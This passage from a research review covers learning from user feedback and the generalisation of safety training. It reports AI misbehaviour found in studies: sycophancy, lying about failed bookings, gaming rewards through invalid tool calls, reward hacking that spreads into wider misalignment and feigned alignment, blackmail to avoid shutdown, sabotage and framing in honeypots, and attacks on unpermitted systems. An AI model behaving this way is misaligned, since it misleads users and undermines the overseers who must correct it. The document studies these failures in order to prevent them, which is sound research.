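Results may also be disappointing because judge models fail to recognise improvements, according to *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026). In the study, two models revised answers from real conversations, with and without the user's feedback. Feedback raised the share of revisions that fixed the problem from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B. When only the revision with feedback fixed the problem, a stronger Gemini model preferred it just 34% and 54% of the time, respectively.

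These figures may overstate the benefit. The stronger Gemini model also judged whether a problem had been fixed, and on real conversations its judgements agreed only weakly with a human annotator's. It checked revisions against the feedback, which favours revisions written with that feedback. Feedback still raised success rates from 86% to 96% and from 43% to 78% on test cases with deliberately inserted errors, where the model's judgements agreed well with a human's.

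The experiment shows that feedback helps correct the answer it refers to, but because it did not train any models, it does not show that the improvement carries over to new requests. A biased judge might account for part of Liu and colleagues' WildBench result, but on MT-Bench the same judge favoured models trained on the criticism.

### The missing curated comparison

None of these studies trains a second model on a matched curated dataset. Jin and colleagues compare training with and without follow-ups, Kleine Buening and colleagues compare filtered with random conversations, and Liu and colleagues compare ways of rewriting answers. Both sides of each comparison use real users' requests. A matched curated set would have as many requests as the real data, but the requests would be designed and the follow-ups would come from labellers or simulated users. The same model would then train on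 it by the same method.

Simulated feedback is probably easier to use than real feedback. Li and colleagues found that the first follow-up was relevant, well founded, specific and actionable in 97% of simulated conversations, compared with 50% of real ones. After they matched the types of task, the figures were 97% and 54%. They trained models on both kinds of feedback but tested them on different benchmarks, so it isn't clear which generalised better.

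Peng and colleagues came closest to a comparison between production-like and curated feedback. They trained a reward model, WildReward, on 186,000 WildChat answers labelled according to the users' follow-ups. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B by DPO on 20,000 prompts from a curated collection, using either WildReward or ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, to choose between Llama's answers. Training with WildReward raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 33.1 to 41.3, while training with ArmoRM raised it to 37.9. On MMLU-Pro, the ArmoRM version scored higher, at 50.3 compared with 48.9. The reward models also had different base models and training methods, so the source of the feedback may not explain the differences.

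### Users who reward bad behaviour

Some users praise a model for doing something it should have refused. Liu and colleagues found that prompts whose answers received praise were slightly more toxic than random prompts. In LMSYS-Chat, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get around the model's restrictions. Users also criticise correct refusals, so training on praise and criticism could teach a model to comply with harmful requests.

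A small number of such labels may have a large effect. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 cases in which users had criticised an appropriate refusal, about 0.3% of the dataset. Without the corrections, their smaller reward model's accuracy at preferring refusals to harmful answers fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, while its accuracy on harmless requests, where the helpful answer was correct, rose from 72.0% to 97.0%. The model had apparently learned to prefer compliance whether or not the request was harmful. The size of the drop is uncertain, because leaving out about 12,000 labels of implied approval also lowered accuracy on refusals, to 68.3%.

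Polite users can mislead a model without meaning to. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small shopping agents each night on attempts that seemed to please simulated users, as judged by a separate model that read the users' reactions. In three of five runs, this model mistook users' polite goodbyes for approval when the agent had bought nothing. The agents in those runs each trained on one to three of these failures on the first night, and their performance collapsed. In a customer-service test, customers could not see whether the agent had completed their request, and 80% of the attempts used for training were failures that customers had thanked the agent for. These models were very small, but a larger model would also lack information that the user never had.

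RLHI and SDPO offer only limited protection against harmful feedback. Jin and colleagues instruct the model, in their rewriting prompt, to follow safety guidelines even if the user suggests otherwise. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, SDPO trains a model towards whatever the user wants. They warn that people could use repeated interactions to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour, and suggest adding principles to the prompt that contains the follow-up. Neither team tested its trained models on a benchmark of harmful requests.

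### Consent

WildChat's users agreed to the publication of their conversations, but someone correcting an answer in an ordinary product may not expect the correction to change a model that other people use. To build RLHI's profiles, a developer must also link a person's conversations and infer their preferences. Liu and colleagues warn that training on conversations could leak private information, and Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency, consent and governance in the use of such data.

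Telling users that a model will learn from their feedback could also change the data. Jin and colleagues expect people to give more feedback if they know this. Useful corrections could then become more common, but anyone who wanted to manipulate the model would also learn how to do so.

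## Live ratings as a reward: the GPT-4o update of April 2025 and Cursor's coding models

ChatGPT's users can also rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A rating carries less information than a written follow-up, but it takes one click and is easy to convert into a reward for reinforcement learning. In April 2025, OpenAI added such ratings to the training of an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. The updated model flattered and agreed with users so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Cursor, which makes a code editor, also trains its models on users' live reactions and reports better results.

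### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving ChatGPT's memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (unwarranted flattery or agreement).

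OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account compares models trained with and without the ratings, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it wrote them.

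OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### What the release tests missed

Before the release, the results of OpenAI's offline evaluations and A/B test had generally looked good. In the A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and measured their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and patterns of use.

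The A/B test therefore measured success partly by the same kind of rating the model was trained on. If users tend to rate flattering answers highly, a more flattering model will do well in both training and testing.

Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. Their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no release test for it. The company trusted the positive ratings over the testers' unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

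OpenAI then said it would treat problems with behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B results looked good. It promised to test for sycophancy, rely more on hands-on testing and, in some cases, run an early trial for volunteers. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The company's later method of replaying real conversations before release could also help if its graders check for sycophancy instead of predicting what users will like.

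### How optimisation widens the gap

A user's rating shows what they liked, which may not be what helped them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more balanced one. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated its answers about 9% higher and were more willing to use it again. They also rated themselves 25% higher on being in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, effects that a thumbs-up button would not have recorded.

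*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions. Some users had adopted and acted on false beliefs that Claude had endorsed, and most of these users still held those beliefs. Ratings are unlikely to alert a developer to this problem when users don't know they have been misled.

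Training can turn a mild preference for agreement into a strong habit, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically. If RLHF works perfectly, the trained model gives each response a probability of

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose that the starting model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time and corrects it otherwise, and that raters prefer agreement 73% of the time, which corresponds to a one-point difference in reward. If β, the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model, is 1, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of e, and the model agrees 40% of the time. With β = 0.5 it agrees 65% of the time, and with β = 0.25, 93%. The model can therefore end up agreeing more often than raters prefer agreement.

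Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it. For each question in a set where the user had made a mistake, they collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others.

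Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worse when people rate answers to their own prompts, since someone with a false belief may prefer an answer that confirms it. They did not test this, but if they are right, users' ratings are riskier than those of independent annotators.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had studied the problem in a controlled experiment before the GPT-4o update, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the model held new conversations, and then they trained it with KTO on the best-rated and worst-rated responses.

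| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit |
| Travel booking | No mention of a failed booking | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice about a risky activity | The user trying it and enjoying it | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | Agreement with the user | Endorse even extreme views |

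The original model had been through safety training and rarely behaved badly, except in some of the conversations about risky activities. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds.

Most real users would probably prefer sound advice from a therapy chatbot, so Williams and colleagues ran a version of the therapy setting in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users' habits while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The profiles of the 2% suggested gullibility or dependence on the chatbot, but the model could also learn to target them without that cue.

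The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, because the benchmarks lacked the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. Conversations like those in training would contain these cues, but usually only the developer has access to such conversations.

Williams and colleagues also tried adding curated safety data. In the therapy setting, this reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. The added data did improve benchmark scores, so it could make a harmful model look safe. They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead discouraged users from travelling, a behaviour the filter was less likely to catch.

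The experiment shows that such behaviour can arise, but not how often it would with real users. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected problems, and they describe the one about risky activities as unrealistic. The results held for several Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. The researchers also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF taught models to mislead human evaluators.

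### Ratings from Meta's users

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) provide later evidence from a real product in *CharacterFlywheel*, though they did not repeat the experiment. While developing 15 versions of a social chatbot for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, they trained models to predict a similar rating, whether a user would give a thumbs-up, but decided that the predictions were unsuitable as rewards for reinforcement learning.

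Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so the predictions favoured flattery. Users also tended to rate the final answer and not the clarifying questions before it, so the predictions favoured long answers over useful questions. Nie and colleagues used the predictions only to help choose answers for supervised fine-tuning. The reward for reinforcement learning came mainly from trained annotators' preferences.

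That curated reward could also fail. The reward model scored version 12 above the previous version 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, but 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testers. In a week-long A/B test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that it had optimised too hard against a reward model fitted to user traffic. It now aims to keep such win rates below 65% and treats disagreement between the two sets of prompts as a warning.

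Recent user prompts were still valuable. Reinforcement learning on prompts sent to the latest version produced 10.6% more engagement per active user than training on prompts sent to earlier versions. This supports combining production-like prompts with curated feedback. However, engagement has the same weakness as ratings, because a flattering chatbot may keep people talking.

### Cursor's completion model

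Cursor's Tab model suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and the programmer presses a key to accept it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company used these reactions to train a version released in September 2025. In a simplified form of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

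$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore maximises its reward by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on possible jumps to other parts of the code.

The training method needs users' reactions to the current model's suggestions, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can collect data for the next step. Releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so data was plentiful.

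The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if programmers had previously accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions, they would now see 790 and accept about 303, while rejections would fall from 700 to 487. Most of the improvement came from leaving out unwanted suggestions, which the reward was designed to encourage.

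### Cursor's coding agent

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes similar training for Composer, Cursor's agent that edits code and runs commands. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. Cursor argues that these simulations reproduce the computer well but the user poorly, and that live training makes simulating the user unnecessary.

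Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model and checks it on a set of benchmarks before release. Each cycle takes about five hours. In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses were 10.3% faster.

Composer also learned to game the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent made an invalid tool call, so the agent learned to avoid a penalty by making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

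The other case was harder to recognise. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Asking is sometimes the right choice, but the reward never penalised excessive questions, and the share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

Cursor reported these gains for its own products, and its posts give no sample sizes or margins of error. The measures may also overlap with the training reward, as they did at OpenAI. For example, an agent could raise the share of its edits that stay in the code by avoiding difficult edits, without becoming more useful.

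Cursor argues that real users make reward gaming easier to detect, because they are trying to get work done and will notice when the agent fails. This is plausible for a broken feature, but much less so for flattery that users enjoy. Live training has not replaced designed environments. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the later Composer 2.5 was trained by reinforcement learning with simulated tools.

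### Why reactions to code are easier to trust

Programmers can read, run and test code, often within minutes. When they accept it, they have often made some attempt to use it, though they can still miss a security flaw for months. People can rarely test personal advice in the same way. *Who's in Charge?* found that under 1% of conversations about software development had the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, compared with about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle.

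Fast feedback is useful only if users have already seen the consequences of the model's response. Composer typically receives feedback within an hour, by which time the programmer may have run or deleted the code. ChatGPT's users can immediately rate advice about ending a relationship, but they may not know for months whether it was good. Cursor's five-hour training cycle lets it correct a faulty reward quickly, but a short cycle doesn't help users judge a response whose consequences take months to appear.

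The people who give the feedback also need to be the ones harmed by errors. A bad code suggestion mainly wastes the time of the programmer who rejects it, although undetected bugs can harm colleagues and customers. Sycophantic advice can harm someone who never rates the answer, such as the other person in the conflicts that Cheng and colleagues studied. In the therapy experiment, the people harmed were the 2% of users who rated the harmful answers highly, so even perfect records of their opinions would not have corrected the model.

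Coding agents may lose some of their advantage as their tasks get longer. Cursor expects users to check in once every few hours at most, and to judge the finished result instead of individual edits, which could make their feedback more informative. But users who rely on the agent's own account of its work will be in much the same position as the simulated travellers, who could not see that their booking had failed.

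## Safety training in chat and behaviour in agent tasks

Developers may train a model to behave safely in chat and then deploy it as an agent that edits files and runs commands, as Anthropic did with Claude 4. One of the best tests of whether such training carries over to agent tasks is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study of models that had learned to cheat.

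### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in its prompts or by training it on synthetic documents. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training in which cheating could earn a reward. The experiment therefore combined production-like environments with curated information about cheating.

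The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in situations unrelated to its training. For example, it cooperated with malicious users and feigned good behaviour. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to broader and more serious kinds. Betley and colleagues had earlier found it in models fine-tuned to write insecure code.

### Safe in chat, unsafe in agent tasks

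The team then gave the model RLHF safety training on ordinary chat prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced the rate of misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but that up to 70% of the earlier rate remained on agentic ones. At 70%, for example, a model that had misbehaved in 40% of attempts at a task would still do so in 28%. A developer who tested the model only in chat would have missed the remaining misalignment.

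A later experiment also found that good conduct in conversation did not carry over to coding. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations. They then trained it in coding environments that rewarded cheating. In some runs, about a quarter of each training step consisted of single-turn questions on which the model was rewarded for following the constitution, including questions about not gaming a metric. Models trained with these questions cheated on held-out coding tasks just as much as models trained without them.

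The constitution did have a lasting effect on single-turn text tasks that invited cheating, where the models cheated about half as often as a version of gpt-oss-20b given the same coding training without learning the constitution. But the experiment was a harsh test of transfer, because the coding environments rewarded cheating while the questions discouraged it. In Anthropic's experiment, the safety training came afterwards.

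Dubiński and colleagues used smaller supervised fine-tuning experiments to study how safety can depend on context. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat, then asked it general questions, such as what it would wish for. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings, 25% were misaligned. In another experiment, a model trained on harmful recipes for fish dishes and harmless recipes for other dishes gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of messages about being bored on a fishing trip, and to none about being bored on a road trip.

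Chat training worked better when it came after the training on insecure code. After 10,000 chat examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time with the Python prompt, though this was still about ten times the rate without it. Here, safety training in chat carried over almost completely to a coding format. However, the model was still answering questions, which is much closer to chat than acting through tools is.

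Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes both a model's general tendencies and its tendencies in particular contexts, and that later safety training may correct only the general ones. In *RL creates split personas*, which reports no new experiments, Betley makes the related argument that reinforcement learning teaches a model to adopt whichever persona is likely to earn a reward in the current context. A model could then behave well in chat and cheat in coding tasks without either behaviour affecting the other.

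### Adding agentic prompts to the safety data

MacDiarmid and colleagues removed much of the remaining misalignment by making the safety prompts more varied and including agentic ones. This remedy is useful but provides limited evidence of generalisation, because the new prompts put the model in the same broad type of situation as the tests it had been failing. The model might have learned a general rule about acting safely with tools, or only how to behave in scenarios like those in its training.

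To test whether safety training generalises across agent tasks, researchers could leave one type of task, such as handling email, out of the training data and test the model on it. Suppose misbehaviour falls from 30% to 5% on the types in the training data. If it falls to 8% on email as well, the model has learned something fairly general. If it falls only to 25%, most of the improvement came from training on tasks similar to the test. A control model trained on the same number of extra chat prompts, in place of the agent tasks, would show whether the gain came just from more safety training.

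Safe behaviour may generalise less easily than the ability to do a task. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. The agents included a simulated drone and a small Llama model working with customer-management software. Both teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe one was harder to imitate on new tasks.

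Their explanation is that small changes in a task can require larger changes in safe behaviour. If f gives the right behaviour for each task, its Lipschitz constant measures how sharply that behaviour can change:

$$\text{Lip}(f) = \sup_{a \neq b} \frac{\lVert f(a) - f(b)\rVert}{\lVert a - b\rVert}$$

Here a and b are two tasks, and the constant is the largest ratio for any pair. With a constant of 2, tasks one unit apart require behaviours at most two units apart, so a model can reliably guess what to do between two training examples. With a constant of 20, the same guess could be badly wrong. Slutzky and colleagues prove that, in a simple control problem and under certain conditions, the constant for safe behaviour can be arbitrarily larger than the one for behaviour that ignores safety. A language model's tasks are far more complicated, so the theorem may explain the failures, but it doesn't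 prove that they happen for this reason.

OpenAI's research includes examples of both narrow and broad generalisation. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about misaligned AI systems before its final training. This made the model less aligned on tests close to the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training and did not extend to more realistic chat and agent tests. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains outside the training data. The realistic scenarios may have helped the training generalise, but the two studies also used different training methods.

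### Changing the prompt instead of the behaviour

In another experiment, MacDiarmid and colleagues changed the training prompts to say that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but its emergent misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. Anthropic has begun to use this method, called inoculation prompting, in Claude's production training.

MacDiarmid and colleagues think a model's pretraining text links cheating with other bad behaviour, and that permission to cheat interrupts this link. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, who helped introduce the method in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), offer a simple mathematical model of another effect. Suppose a model shows a trait 10% of the time normally and 80% of the time when told to, and training rewards always showing it. Training has to raise the rate by 90 percentage points without the instruction, but by only 20 with it. If that 20-point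 increase carries over fully to ordinary prompts, the model will show the trait 30% of the time after training, instead of 100%.

The wording of a prompt can therefore change what a model learns from the same behaviour and reward. Developers who copy tasks from production also have to decide what to tell the model about which solutions are acceptable.

Inoculated models can still misbehave in certain contexts. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that models inoculated while training on insecure code were rarely misaligned by default, but could become misaligned when told that they wrote insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained models to adopt a harmful persona under the instruction to "adopt an unexpected character", and even telling some of them never to do so brought the persona back.

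The problem was smaller when a model trained on its own responses. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then used the same prompt with unrelated questions. The model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own responses and 21.6% after training on another model's. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data lowered the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. Anthropic's reinforcement learning used the model's own attempts and reasoning, which may be why inoculation worked so well there. When MacDiarmid and colleagues instead rewrote the prompts of finished attempts and used the edited attempts for supervised fine-tuning, the model became misaligned, especially in agentic tests.

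Permission to reward hack also seems to work better in the prompt than in earlier training. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model endorsed this view, even in debate, but became more misaligned after learning to cheat than a model that had never seen the documents. On an average of ten measures of misbehaviour, scaled from 0 to 1, individual runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 with the documents and 0.25 to 0.36 without them. With an inoculation prompt, models that cheated scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

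### The UK AI Security Institute's partial replication

Outsiders cannot repeat Anthropic's experiment exactly, because its model and environments are private. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published a version with open models, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained two Olmo 3 models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models on programming-contest problems that allowed three kinds of cheating, and told the models about the cheats through prompts or synthetic documents.

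Most models learned to cheat, but wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. The table shows the percentage of responses judged misaligned in some of the most misaligned runs. The average covers all six tests the team adapted from Anthropic's study, including two sets of chat questions and two agentic tests in which the model could disrupt a monitoring system or frame a colleague.

| Model | Source of information about cheating | Average | Chat questions, two sets | Monitor test | Colleague test |
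|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 12.8 | 2.5 and 5.5 | 4.0 | 65.0 |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 10.0 | 3.5 and 7.5 | 10.0 | 39.0 |
| Olmo 32B | Documents | 6.3 | 2.1 and 1.5 | 9.0 | 25.0 |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4 | 1.2 and 3.0 | 7.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1 | 1.3 and 1.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |

In the Olmo runs, the colleague test accounts for most of the average. The four results shown in each row add up to nearly the total for all six tests, so the results of the other two must be close to zero.

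These models misbehaved more in agentic tests than in chat, even though they had received no chat safety training after learning to cheat. Some of the difference between chat and agent results may therefore come from the models or the tests. This doesn't undermine Anthropic's finding about safety training, because that finding comes from comparing results on the same tests before and after the training.

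Golechha and colleagues also used a stricter judge, after finding that the original judges sometimes counted confused or meaningless answers from open models as misaligned. The stricter judge would lower their misalignment rates compared with Anthropic's. Olmo 32B may also be resistant to emergent misalignment, since fine-tuning it directly on insecure code raised its average misalignment by only about 4 points.

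Their test of inoculation was inconclusive. The highest rates in the monitor and colleague tests came from runs with inoculation prompts, the opposite of Anthropic's result. But they tried each prompt in only one run of Olmo 7B. They also trained with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which they later suspected had reduced misalignment. Jose and Stastny ran five repeats in each condition and found a clear benefit from inoculation.

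### Reward hacking without severe misalignment

Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found almost no wider misbehaviour. They trained Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, and GPT-OSS 120B on a varied set of coding environments and let the models discover the cheats themselves. Both models learned to cheat and sometimes did so in unfamiliar environments. But they scored close to zero on Anthropic's six misalignment tests, except that Kimi sometimes failed the monitor test, both before and after training.

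| Study | Models | Told about cheats | Environments | Wider misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Anthropic's pretrained model | Yes | Production coding tasks | Strong |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | Yes | Contest problems, three cheats | Inconsistent |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 103 altered coding problems | Strong |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS 120B | No | Varied coding tasks, many cheats | Almost none |

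One possible explanation is that documents or prompts describing cheats lead a model to treat cheating as a single trait, which it already associates with malice. Without them, it may learn each cheat as just another way to pass a test. Anthropic found misalignment with prompts alone, so synthetic documents are not essential, but prompts could have a similar effect.

In the UK replication's prompted runs, the model was also told not to cheat, so it was learning to disobey. Yudelson and Ivanov tested this by adding a strongly worded ban partway through training. Cheating fell briefly and then rose again, but no broader misalignment appeared. But the model had already learned to cheat by then, so a ban from the start might have had a different effect.

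The choice of model probably matters too. GPT-OSS 120B showed little misalignment in either the UK replication or Yudelson and Ivanov's study, although the environments were quite different. But both it and Kimi became misaligned after supervised fine-tuning on insecure code. OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS extensively in reasoning and safety, whereas Anthropic started from a pretrained model. Llama 3.3 70B had also been trained as an assistant, though, so prior assistant training does not always prevent the effect.

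Yudelson and Ivanov also considered whether a model trained in varied environments learns a collection of separate tricks, while one trained on a few cheats that always work learns that it is a cheater. They doubt that this explains why their results differ from Anthropic's, because Anthropic's environments were probably at least as varied as their own. Yudelson and Ivanov's training may also have been too short or poorly tuned. Repeating it with the same model and environments, with and without information about the cheats, would directly test whether that information explains the difference.

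Tests may also miss misbehaviour. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments that Anthropic knew were vulnerable to cheating. To get a higher score in simulated security tests, the model attacked systems it had no permission to touch, which it had never done before this training. But it appeared aligned in tests with no obvious grader or no way to gain reward by misbehaving. Yudelson and Ivanov's models likewise showed almost no undesired behaviour in tests without a clear or guessable reward, and their result might be milder partly because few of their misalignment tests offered one.

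## Training close to the test and far from it: Anthropic's "Teaching Claude Why"

Adding agent tasks to the safety data reduced misbehaviour in Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment, but those tasks were broadly the same type as the tests. In *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic compared training data that nearly copied a test with data less like it, such as ordinary chat and fiction.

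### Blackmail in a simulated company

The test comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of simulations from 2025. In one of them, a model handles a company's email and has the goal of serving American interests. It learns that the company is about to shut it down, and that the employee carrying out the shutdown is having an affair. The model can accept the shutdown or threaten to expose the affair. In two similar tests, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Researchers call such tests honeypots because they tempt the model to misbehave. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic, which had seen no such behaviour in real deployments.

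The team considered three explanations: safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training in other skills had harmful side effects, or safety training had failed to cover situations of this kind. Anthropic now thinks the gap in coverage was largely responsible. Claude 4's safety data was almost all chat without tools, so a model acting as an agent may have fallen back on its pretraining text, which includes many stories about badly behaved AI.

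Two findings support this. When the team replaced the name Claude with a random name in the research-sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often, as if its safety training applied mainly to the character called Claude. The team also ran a scaled-down version of its safety training on a smaller model. Misbehaviour fell slightly and soon levelled off, but it should have risen if the training had been rewarding it. This run concentrated on safety data, however, so it provides little evidence about possible side effects of training in coding and other skills.

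### Training on scenarios like the test

The obvious remedy was to train on the test situation itself. Anthropic had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and finds an unethical way to achieve it. The model responded to these scenarios, and a judge removed the responses in which it misbehaved. Anthropic then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining examples (30M tokens).

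Every example showed an assistant resisting nearly the same temptation as in the tests, yet average misbehaviour across the three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting responses with the reward model from Claude's RLHF training worked even less well. The team believes that this reward model, like Claude, was poor at recognising good conduct in these situations.

Changing how the model explained its choices made a much larger difference. The team added an instruction to the system prompt while generating responses, then deleted that instruction before training. The most effective instruction told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. Training on the resulting responses reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and increasing the data to about 85M tokens reduced it to about 1%. The results were similar when the team cut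 each dataset to 8,000 examples, so the improvement to 3% did not come from having more examples.

Both kinds of response rejected the unethical option. In an example without the added instruction, the model analysed its goals at length and dismissed sabotage in two sentences. In an example with the instruction, the model set out its obligations, criticised the unfair measure the company was using to judge it, and planned to object through proper channels. This reasoning appeared in the visible response because the team had switched off the model's separate private reasoning.

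Training the model on well-behaved responses reduced later misbehaviour further when those responses followed an instruction to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. This works like inoculation prompting in reverse, because the instruction makes good behaviour less likely and training has to do more to produce it.

Training on the test scenarios did not improve results on Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, a broader set of held-out checks. A model can pass the honeypots by learning a narrow rule, such as not harming people to avoid a shutdown, which would not help with flattery or falsified records. The training also made the honeypots less informative, since a good score no longer showed how the model would act in situations it had not been trained on.

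Anthropic saw the same pattern in its released models. It trained only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on these scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never used blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. The models also differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Anthropic still considers direct training sensible for narrow problems, such as a specific jailbreak.

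### Advising people with dilemmas

The team's best dataset, "difficult advice", consists of conversations in which a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and asks Claude what to do. It contains no honeypots. In one conversation, the user protects a power grid from cyberattacks. Staff must approve any defensive measure affecting more than 10% of the network, and attackers are exploiting the delay. The user asks whether to raise the threshold to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to pick a number without knowing the grid, asks why an earlier automated response caused a blackout, and suggests ways to speed up approval without giving up human control.

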